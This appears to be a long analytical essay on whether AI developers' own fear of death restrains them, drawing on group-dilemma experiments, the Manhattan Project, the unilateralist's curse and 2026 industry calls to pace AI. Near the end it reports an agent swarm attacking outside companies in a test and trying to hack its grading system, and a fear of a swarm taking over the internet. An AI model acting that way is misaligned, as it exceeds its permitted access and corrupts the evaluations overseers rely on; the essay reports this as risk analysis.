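In another version, the eight members chose one after another and could see whether somebody had already destroyed the donation. After somebody had, about 95% of the later members kept the money. Only two of the 30 groups saved their donation. Employees of an AI company are in a similar position if they can see that their colleagues are continuing the work.

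The death of every mouse makes groups look more corrupting than they are, because one selfish person was enough to kill all of a group's mice. Even if group members had been exactly as selfish as people deciding alone, a group of eight would have had less than a 1% chance of saving its mice. An AI company needs hundreds of people to go along, because one willing engineer can't build a leading system. The more relevant finding is therefore that the share of people who took the money rose from 46.0% alone to 58.6% in groups.

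A company can also replace people who refuse. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide huge losses at the energy company Enron. If he had refused, he said, "they would have just found another CFO". He added that this didn't excuse him. If a company has plenty of willing applicants, a refusal by half its engineers may only delay a project. Refusal is more effective when skills are scarce or when many people leave together.

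In the mouse experiment, 17.9% of participants who were certain that their choice would make no difference still turned down the money. A minority like that could matter in a project that depends on a small number of specialists.

The stakes in these experiments were small, and those who took the money harmed only others. Builders would be risking their own lives, so they have a motive for restraint that the participants lacked. But a small chance of changing the outcome weakens this motive too. If resigning has a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping the project, even a strong fear of death gives an employee only a weak reason to resign.

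### Groups with their own money at risk

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) gave €40 to each student in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, every player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost everything with a probability they had been told in advance. Ten groups played at each of three probabilities.

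Reaching the target cost an average of €20 per player, so players who shared the cost equally would each keep €20. The table compares this with what they could expect if nobody paid anything:

| Chance of losing everything if the fund falls short | Each keeps if all pay equally | Each expects if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
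| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk of loss was 90%, five of the ten groups narrowly missed the target, even though every player would have been far better off in a group that reached it. The sceptic would have expected all ten to succeed. Groups came much closer to the target when the risk was high, so people did respond to the danger, but wanting to avoid a loss didn't guarantee that they would avoid it.

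The groups that faced a 10% risk made no mistake, because on average paying would have cost them more than it saved. But suppose a thousand bystanders would also have lost €40 each if the fund fell short. The players' own incentives would have been the same, even though saving the bystanders' money would have been well worth €120. This is closer to the situation of a builder who sees a 10% chance of extinction and counts only a few lives.

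In later experiments, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, players almost always avoided a catastrophe when they knew exactly how much effort would prevent it. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did little harm. But cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the dangerous threshold lay, because nobody could tell whether their own contribution would make the difference. AI developers are closer to this last case, because a developer who believes that models become dangerous at some unknown scale can always hope that the next one is still safe.

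*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that players also did better when they could tell each other how they felt and what they expected to happen, even in culturally mixed groups. Communication made cooperative players more willing to keep paying after others had paid too little, but it did not sway committed free riders.

These games fit several companies or governments better than a single company, because the players had no boss. A chief executive who wants to stop a project can order the staff to stop. That is a real advantage of organisations, but the chief executive can just as easily order them to continue.

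### A careful organisation can still launch too early

Suppose an organisation does listen to its members. In the 2015 model of timing, the partnership of a million people from the table would wait until the extinction probability had fallen to 2.4%, twice the 1.2% that society should accept. If the danger falls by 10% a year, the partnership would launch between six and seven years too early.

Counting the cheaper goods and better medicine that the partners would receive along with everyone else would raise the partnership's threshold further. This partnership is also unusually careful. By contrast, a company whose leaders would accept a 10% risk would launch about 20 years before society should.

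The sceptic agreed that private organisations and national governments make worse decisions than a supremely competent and benevolent world government would. But the sceptic rejected the stronger claim that they would race to launch a dangerous AI as soon as they could, without regard for reasonable safety concerns. The sceptic had said earlier that people won't build an AI capable of a major disaster unless they are reasonably sure that they can control it.

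But the original argument doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because its conclusion is only that a selfish builder will accept more risk than society should want. A company could take safety seriously, test its system for years and reduce the danger to 5%, and launching the system would still expose eight billion people to that chance of death.

Barnett, who doubted that private and social incentives differ much, pointed out that politicians can have a reason to slow AI down. An export control or a tariff may slow progress for everyone, while the officials behind it get the credit. This is a fair point, so private and political incentives could partly cancel out. But it is separate from the argument about builders' lives, because a politician who delays AI for the wrong reasons doesn't make a company weigh the risks more carefully.

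### When smaller groups can build it

Even if large organisations hold back, the ability to build dangerous AI may spread to smaller groups. The 2015 reply was that this could happen immediately if computers were cheap by then and the last steps needed only better algorithms. The large organisations' restraint would then last only until a group with less to lose, or more to gain per member, caught up.

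The sceptic expected government regulation, and also answered that people could have made the same argument about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which individuals or small groups could build in principle. In practice there had been perhaps one biological attack, the anthrax letters of 2001 in the United States, and a few chemical ones, none of which did much damage. Making such weapons work on a large scale takes real expertise and organisation. The sceptic expected the same of AI, because turning a research paper into a system capable of a major disaster would take a lot of engineering.

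The comparison with weapons is reassuring about the engineering. But a terrorist who obtains the design of a nuclear bomb still needs enriched uranium, whereas someone who obtains a finished AI model needs computers to run it but doesn't have to build it again. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) considers the differences between AI and nuclear weapons more significant than the similarities, partly because AI development is spread across tens of firms and countries.

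Regulation might stop small groups from building dangerous AI, but if it has to, those groups' own wish to live wasn't enough to stop them. The sceptic could consistently say that large organisations will restrain themselves and that governments only have to deal with the rest. Everyone's safety would then depend on governments as well as on the builders' fear of dying.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

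The Manhattan Project is the best-known case of an organisation that considered whether its work might kill everyone. Its physicists examined whether an atomic explosion could ignite the air, and Arthur Compton reportedly set the highest acceptable risk of this at about three in a million.

*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, by the science writer Horgan, includes an interview about the episode with Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. At a 1942 meeting of perhaps eight physicists at Berkeley, Edward Teller suggested that two nitrogen nuclei in the air might fuse, releasing energy that could make the reaction spread. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to go and tell his superior, Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe worked through the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". By his account, Teller and Oppenheimer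 soon agreed.

At Los Alamos, Teller had Emil Konopinski study in more detail whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. *How much risk with first nuclear explosion test?* summarises the resulting 1946 report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller. The air is too thin and unconfined for fusion to sustain itself, and the heat escapes too quickly. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) describes a large margin of safety even for an enormous thermonuclear bomb.

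The famous limit comes from an interview Compton gave the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. Accounts of the interview give different numbers. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* and Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* give three in a million, but Horgan gives one in three million, a ninth as large. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the larger figure means roughly 7,000 expected deaths and the smaller one fewer than 800.

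When H. C. Dudley repeated Buck's story in 1975, Bethe rejected the number and replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In the letter that Inside Science quotes, he wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He told Horgan that he had been completely certain of this before the first test, in July 1945, and that his only worry was whether a part he had helped to design would work. Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether the test would set the atmosphere on fire, but Bethe remembered this as a joke to relieve the tension.

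The physicists' own accounts suggest that at least those who had seen the calculations knew the bomb test would not kill everyone. An online post, *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, calls entirely false the popular story that the scientists tested the bomb without knowing whether everyone would die.

This gives the sceptic some support, because somebody raised the alarm, senior people took it seriously, and experts checked the answer before the test. If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, it was also far stricter than self-interest required, since a purely selfish person who valued their life at $10 million would accept that risk for $30. He was evidently thinking about humanity, as his reported remark about accepting Nazi rule also suggests.

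But the check never required the organisation to give up anything important. A few physicists spent some time on a calculation, and it gave the answer everyone wanted. According to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer felt they had to press ahead while they looked for that answer, because they feared a German bomb. Nobody knows what they would have done if the calculation had given a risk of 1%.

The case also shows how few people can be involved in such a decision. More than 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, and most didn't know that they were building a bomb or that anyone had wondered whether it might ignite the atmosphere, so their desire to live had no influence on the outcome. According to Bethe, even Compton, one of the most senior people responsible for the decision, went on worrying for years and never saw the best evidence, which was in Bethe's calculations and Konopinski's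 better ones.

AI developers have no equivalent of Konopinski's calculation. The physicists could work out how quickly burning air would lose heat, and the margin was so large that small errors didn't matter. Nobody can yet calculate how a superintelligent system would behave. An AI company that asks the same question will probably get a range of opinions, and its leaders can choose which to believe.

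### Nuclear brinkmanship

One participant in the 2015 exchange also raised the example of organisations much larger than any company. The participant asked how the world came so close to nuclear war during the Cold War, and again more recently, if large organisations never risk extinction for private benefits, and cited an article's argument that Vladimir Putin was raising the nuclear threat to Europe, and so to Russia itself, because he thought the gamble was good for Russia.

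Brinkmanship means using a shared danger as a threat. One side takes steps that make war more likely for both, hoping that the other will back down. This works only if the danger is real, or the other side at least thinks it is.

In October 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from the island. President Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. The United States had about 186 million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-three chance of a war that killed only a tenth of them would mean an expected loss of about $62 trillion, more than ten times the country's 1962 output in today's money. By the sceptic's method, a country should never run such a risk for anything short of its own survival, but Kennedy did so on the advice of a small group.

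This is strong evidence against the claim that a large membership makes an organisation refuse to gamble with its members' lives. It is weaker evidence that a company would take such a gamble for profit. Kennedy thought that leaving the missiles in place would also be dangerous, so he was comparing one risk of war with another. Few people at the time expected a nuclear war to kill everyone. He also faced an armed rival, and fear of a catastrophe restrains people least in that situation.

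The crisis also ended without a war. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, while Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The sceptic could say that fear of death worked in the end, since both leaders looked for a way out once they saw how close they were to war. But each had only one rival to bargain with, and could see from aerial photographs or ships' movements whether the other was backing down. The head of an AI company who becomes frightened at the last moment may have several rivals and no comparable way to check that they have stopped.

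## How disagreement about the danger changes who decides

AI researchers disagree about how dangerous their own work is, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev both believed that a nuclear war would be a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, while the rest thought it less likely. If any one of several developers can build the system, the one least worried about the danger may decide for everyone.

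### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing the discovery is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread. All of them want to do what is best for the world, but the most optimistic one decides for the group. The unilateralist's curse is that such steps happen too often when any one of several actors can take them without the others' agreement.

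In the model, each actor estimates the value of a project, and the estimates contain independent random errors. Let *q* be the chance that one actor wrongly judges a harmful project to be worthwhile. The chance that at least one of *n* actors goes ahead is then

$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

If each of ten actors has a 10% chance (*q*) of wrongly going ahead, at least one of them will do so 65% of the time.

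Nobody in this model is selfish, and the estimates are no more likely to be too high than too low. The average of the ten estimates would probably be close to the truth, but the highest estimate determines what happens. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an object's value wins it and pays too much.

Selfishness makes the curse worse because a selfish builder accepts a higher risk of extinction, so a smaller underestimate of the danger is enough for it to go ahead. Suppose ten builders independently estimate the extinction risk of a project, where the true probability is 5% and about two-thirds of their estimates are within a factor of three of it.

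| Builders' acceptance threshold | Chance that a given builder goes ahead | Chance that at least one of ten does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2% (society's, in the earlier example) | 10% | 64% |
| 2.5% (a very rich founder who wants only money, with γ = 1.5) | 26% | 95% |
| 5% | 50% | 99.9% |

Ten builders who cared only about humanity would probably still launch this project. Ten selfish ones almost certainly would.

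### Shared errors and vetoes

The 65% figure assumes that the actors make mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same study, they are right or wrong together, and the chance that somebody goes ahead is 10%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 40%. AI companies read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so their errors are probably quite correlated.

But shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. If ten actors err independently, six or more will wrongly approve the project only about once in 7,000 cases, but a unanimous vote is no more reliable than a single study if they all rely on that study. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* describes a majority who all took their opinion from the same guru.

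Giving every actor a veto reverses the problem. If any of the ten actors can block a project, a harmful one will almost never happen. But if the project is good and each actor has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, at least one will block it 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call this the same curse in reverse, and suggest that some vetoes in the United Nations Security Council may be examples. In the 2025 discussion, Matthew Barnett similarly said that regulators with a veto over AI could block beneficial progress, and that the curse is mainly a worry when a project is bad, since it usually helps good projects proceed.

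If an international pause works only when every capable country joins, the most optimistic country can block the pause and then build the AI.

### Correcting for the curse

An actor who understands the curse can allow for it. The actor's decision matters only if nobody else goes ahead, and in that case the others have probably seen something that worried them. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, in a group of four, each actor should go ahead only if it estimates the project's value to be above zero by at least one standard deviation of the error in its estimates.

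*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* develops this idea for researchers who must decide separately whether to publish a risky paper. They can't solve the problem by all staying silent. If everyone did that whatever they thought, silence would reveal nothing about their opinions, and each would have reason to trust their own impression again. One stable solution is for researchers with a favorable impression to publish only some of the time. With 15 researchers whose impressions are right 75% of the time, each should publish with a probability of about 15%. The table shows what happens in that case, if a harmful paper is as bad as a useful one is good:

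| Rule | A harmful paper gets out | A useful paper stays unpublished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each follows their own impression | 99% | Almost never |
| Each allows for being the only one to act | 43% | 18% |
| The majority decides | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Allowing for the curse helps a lot, but voting works far better because it uses everyone's information. A commenter points out that the model assumes people's errors are independent.

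A selfish builder has reason to make the same correction, because rivals' reluctance to launch is evidence that a launch could kill the builder too. In a race, though, the builder can't easily tell whether rivals are holding back because they fear the danger or because their systems aren't ready.

In practice, people correct too little for the possibility that others know more. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, doctors and elected policymakers. Participants often acted alone when the action looked only slightly better than the alternative. They were also more cautious because they disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome. This caution reduced the excess of people acting alone when only a few could act and they knew the stakes were high.

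That is somewhat encouraging, since few companies can build the most advanced AI. But a company that expects a rival to launch anyway won't feel solely responsible for the outcome.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone. It cites people such as Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved Americans escape, and argues that a general rule of conformity would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm so far, perhaps because people used to defer too much to authority. But past success is weak evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record a failure.

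### Fear of a less careful rival

Bostrom and colleagues assume a project's value doesn't depend on who carries it out. Many AI developers think it does, because they trust themselves more than they trust their rivals. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan calls the resulting incentive the "saviour premium".

In Tan's basic model, fear of catastrophe cancels out because the danger is the same whoever launches. If a developer thinks its own system is safer, the fear becomes a reason to launch first. The saviour premium is

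$$D\,(p_{\text{rival}}-p_{\text{self}})$$

where *D* is what the developer loses in a disaster and the two probabilities are the extinction risks it sees in its rival's system and its own.

For example, suppose deployment costs 1, a disaster causes a loss of 100, and a developer puts the risk of disaster at 10% for its own system and 12% for its rival's. If it launches first, its expected loss is 11: 10 from the risk of disaster and 1 from deployment. If it lets the rival launch, its expected loss is 12. It should therefore launch even if winning brings no prize, whereas if both risks were 10%, it would need a prize of at least 1.1. If the loss from a disaster is 1,000 instead of 100, the saviour premium rises from 2 to 20, so a developer that fears disaster more has a stronger reason to launch first.

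Tan treats this as a form of the unilateralist's curse, but the incentive isn't always harmful. If someone is certain to launch and this developer's system really is safer, everyone is better off if it goes first. But the rival may believe the same about its own system. If both systems actually carry an 11% risk, both developers are sincerely trying to prevent a more dangerous launch, but neither makes the world safer by going first. Rushing can also eliminate a real safety advantage. If it raises the developer's own risk from 10% to 13%, the rival's launch would have been less dangerous.

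The argument also depends on how likely the rival is to launch. Leaving aside the prize and the cost of deployment, a developer should go first only if the chance of a rival launch is greater than $p_{\text{self}}/p_{\text{rival}}$, which is 83% in the example. For a developer who believes its system is ten times safer than its rival's, the threshold is only 10%. Overconfidence in its own safety work can therefore lead a developer to believe that launching first protects the public, even when the rival would probably have waited.

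### Three explanations for a reckless launch

A developer might launch a system with a 5% chance of killing everyone for any of three reasons, and each calls for a different response. In the earlier example, society should accept a risk of at most 1.2%.

- **Knowingly imposing an externality.** The developer believes that the risk is 2%, and accepts it because nearly all of the loss would fall on other people.
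- **An honest mistake.** The developer believes that the risk is 0.5%. If that were true, society should go ahead too, so a perfectly unselfish person with the same belief would also launch.
- **Self-serving belief.** The developer once thought the risk was 5%, but came to believe in 0.5% because the lower number allowed the project to continue.

Honest and self-serving optimists may sound alike, and both may be sincere, but they treat evidence differently. An honest optimist would change their mind given strong enough evidence, while a self-serving one looks harder for flaws in bad news than in good news.

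An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) distinguishes the curse from optimism bias. If bias raises everyone's estimates of a project's value, even a single actor may go ahead with a very harmful project. The curse requires several actors but can occur without bias.

Self-interest can also cause honest mistakes, because a builder has too little reason to find out how large the danger is. Research that would cut the extinction probability by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 to someone who counts only their own life and values it at $10 million. It is worth $82 trillion to everyone alive, at the same value per life. A builder who neglects such research may sincerely believe the system is safe, but the neglect results from an externality.

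### Disagreement and competition

Barnett thinks ordinary disagreement explains most of what AI companies do. In his comments on *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, he called the reason for the apparent race "epistemic, not game-theoretic". People put different numbers into a model like Jones's because they disagree about how much economic growth matters and how quickly the danger rises.

As a test, he suggested that companies that wanted an industry-wide slowdown but felt unable to slow down alone would lobby for rules requiring one. In 2025 he knew of no such lobbying, although companies' public positions have changed since then. The test is useful but imperfect, because a company that wants a global rule might not lobby for it if it thinks the effort is hopeless.

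The survey partly supports Barnett, since about half of the researchers put the chance of catastrophe below 10%. But disagreement about the facts doesn't rule out an externality. Someone who puts the chance at 5% is also in that half, and a 5% risk of extinction is four times what society should accept in the example.

Barnett's main opponent in the discussion replied that disagreement makes competition worse, because the least worried developers raise the danger that everyone else faces. Tan's model shows how. When a disaster costs 100, a developer with no rivals needs a prize of 12.2, as in the earlier example. If there are nine rivals, each with an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that the system is safe, the chance that at least one of them deploys is 61%, and the prize the developer needs falls to 5.4.

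Other worried developers can make the same calculation, which makes it more likely that somebody will deploy and further lowers the prize needed to justify deploying. All of them may eventually deploy for a prize of little more than 1.1, although most would have held back if they had trusted the others to hold back too.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Barnett's opponent agreed that most companies and governments wouldn't want a permanent ban even without competition, because they think the benefits outweigh the downsides. But he thought the leaders who really expect to build AGI would take an extra year or two for safety work if they had no rivals. So Barnett's explanation may account for why companies build AI at all, while competition may explain why they hurry.

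### How builders talk themselves into it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence would kill everyone. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the book's online supplement, they give their answer to why anyone would build it if they are right.

They give some weight to the cynical explanation that developers expect the disaster to happen anyway and want to get rich first. They quote Elon Musk, who said AI was coming whether or not he took part and that he would "rather be a participant." But they think such explanations make people look more calculating than they are.

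They consider self-deception quite ordinary. Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the same lead he insisted was safe, and the rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. These cases show that wanting to live doesn't always prevent a fatal mistake, though they don't show how often fear does stop people.

People can also get used to high risks. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years, whereas AI researchers casually exchange double-digit percentage estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these researchers to anesthetists, whose patients died at a rate of 1 to 10 per 10,000 for more than two decades. The rate seemed acceptable compared with the dangers of surgery, but simple monitoring standards later cut it about a hundredfold.

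Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that some founders don't fully believe their own warnings. A person may accept an argument about extinction without imagining that their own children will die. If so, someone who says the risk is 10% might act as if it were 0.1%. A high public estimate therefore doesn't prove that a builder is knowingly gambling with other people's lives.

The last part of their account is about who becomes a founder. Some people in 2015 thought that making superintelligence safe would be very hard, but "none of them founded OpenAI." This selection resembles the unilateralist's curse, but it happens before anyone has built anything. If 1,000 people could start an AI company and only the 1% who think it safe do so, there will be ten companies whose founders all agree that it is safe. Their agreement is very weak evidence of safety, because everyone who disagreed stayed out.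 Bostrom and colleagues raise the same problem for voting. A vote among those able to act leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought using it would be wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that some reasons for building AI are excuses. They point out that researchers now say China would otherwise build superintelligence first, but didn't say this when OpenAI began. The timing is suspicious, although researchers could now sincerely believe a reason that played no part in their original decision. Yudkowsky and Soares's account is worth taking seriously because they spoke to many of the founders before the companies started. But they are also among the companies' strongest critics, and they present much of their account as guesswork.

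### People who would accept a successor

Some people wouldn't regard it as a great loss if AI replaced humanity. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes an account of an argument between Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Page expected different kinds of intelligence to compete until the best won. When Musk objected that machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", someone who favors humans over digital life. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), has asked whether it would be so bad if AI killed everyone and humans were not "the final form of intelligent life in the universe".

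A builder with such views would lose less from extinction than most people would. If Grace's developer values humanity's future at ten careers, a 1% extinction risk is as bad for them as losing a tenth of a career. If they also think a future of AI successors would be 90% as good, the same risk is only as bad as losing a hundredth of a career. The developer would still lose their own life, unless they expect, as Page did, that humans will merge with machines.

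Barnett takes a milder view in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He expects that even AIs whose preferences differ from ours would probably be conscious and share many human moral concepts. He sees little reason to think them less deserving of life and liberty than humans, and would be happy to give them some control of the future, just as he would be happy to give some to human children. A person can hold this view and still think human extinction would be terrible.

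Part of the disagreement is about facts. Yudkowsky and Soares also think it would be a tragedy never to build AI smarter than humans, but they say Page and Sutton wrongly assume that greater intelligence brings greater goodness. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, humanity's AI successors might create nothing that even Page or Sutton would value.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that only a few people accept human extinction, but one would be enough if that person controlled a system capable of causing it. A builder who wants humanity to survive can take rivals' reluctance to build such a system as a sign that they have underestimated the danger, but a builder who is content for AI to replace humanity may think the rivals are simply too attached to their own species.

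## What AI developers and their staff say and do

Few AI developers talk like Page or Sutton. Most of those who discuss human extinction in public call it a disaster, and several think AI has a substantial chance of causing it.

### The risks that leaders admit to

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human aims, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post and others by current and former AI company staff. Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates from better-known people.

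| Person | Estimate | What it refers to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk, head of SpaceX and its AI division | About 20% | "Doom" |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10% to 25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks | 10% to 20% (August 2026) | "Doom" |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% (September 2026) | AI killing all humans within a decade |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom" |
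| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom" |

These people's estimates cover different outcomes. Hubinger means the death of every human, whereas people might survive the catastrophe Amodei describes. Scribner notes that some people's definition of doom also includes the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

The numbers are also guesses, as Hinton said of his own when he gave it to CNN. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) complains that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific but has no data behind it. The lack of data is a good reason not to read much into the difference between 10% and 20%. But builders have to act on some guess, and one who guesses 10% should behave very differently from one who guesses 0.1%.

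In the earlier calculations, a very rich founder motivated only by money had little reason to accept a risk above about 2.5%. Musk's and Amodei's estimates are several times that, but they can't be used directly in those formulas because they cover the danger from all AI. A selfish developer cares about the risk that its own project adds. If Musk thinks the total risk is 20% and would still be 19% without his company, then the company adds only one percentage point.

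In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also writes that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers work, and that people were wrong to picture building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. In the timing models, too, safety work gradually lowers *p*.

Surveys cover many more people than these public statements. In the late-2023 survey mentioned earlier, of more than 2,700 AI researchers, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. A newer survey, by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, asked 272 experts how likely catastrophic harm is between 2025 and 2030 if companies carry on as they are. According to Scribner, the estimates ranged from 12.8% for harm from false information to 21.5% for harm from dangerous AI capabilities.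 A catastrophe caused by false information would presumably leave most people alive, so these estimates can't be used to update the older ones for extinction.

### The lobbying that Barnett didn't see

In 2025, Matthew Barnett said he knew of no AI developers that lobbied for limits on the whole industry. He took this as a sign that they didn't want AI to advance much more slowly.

Within about a year, several of them were asking for limits. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 28 July, AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, from Anthropic, OpenAI,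 Google, Meta and smaller companies. Amodei was one of them. The total had passed 1,200 by the next day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

The signatories asked the US government to back work with other countries on ways to "deliberately pace" the development of AI by AI, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and left open when to use these methods. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but its statement, quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

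*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believed no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place across the industry.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that his main rivals agreed within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, thought the details needed work but that "the direction is correct".

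Barnett's observation is therefore out of date, but it may well have been right when he made it. Amodei says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of the time. In January 2026 he still called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, since about the summer, AI had been doing much more of the work of building the next AI. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies during a test and tried to hack the system grading the agents. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

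This sequence partly supports both sides of the 2025 argument. Barnett said that companies kept going because of their beliefs about the danger, not because of competition, and Amodei's account of his own views fits that. But once Amodei thought the danger was large, he began to describe a trap in which commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and companies would need to coordinate to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The game models predict this change. In them, developers who think *p* is low prefer a race to a halt and have no reason to ask for limits, and they begin to want an agreement only when their estimate of *p* rises.

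### What they want governments to do

Amodei's September plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
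3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also argued that if democracies slowed down on their own by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Lifland and colleagues are less worried about this, because a slowdown would leave Chinese companies with weaker American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal.

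On 30 November Amodei followed this with an outline for legislation. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists its main proposals: mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Under the outline, the government could also stop a company from training or releasing a model. Amodei thinks only a law can make every company comply. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not develop AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it's possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

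Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published their own proposal the same day. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and want developers to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each new threshold. They warn that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. But in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and praise competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. People who felt trapped by competition would probably be less enthusiastic about it. In a commentary on the proposal, also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

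Other companies' leaders were less specific. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Even a purely selfish builder could support a delay of that length. Suppose that the risk is 10% today and that safety work halves it every year. In Bostrom's timing model, a selfish person with 40 years left to live should wait about a year and a half, until the risk is down to 3.4%. In Binder's model, humanity should wait about six years, until the risk is 0.14%, if it counts future people and faces other extinction risks of 0.1% a year. A builder who asks for a year or two may therefore be acting out of concern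 for everyone or only out of fear for their own life.

The selfish person's answer depends heavily on how fast safety work reduces the risk. If it cut the risk by only a tenth each year, that person would launch immediately at a risk of 10%, because waiting a year would lower the risk by only one percentage point and carry a 2.5% chance of dying of something else.

### What they do without a law

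Barnett also expected that trapped developers would race ahead until everyone faced the same limits. Anthropic has been a little more restrained. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei also says the company has pushed back its releases.

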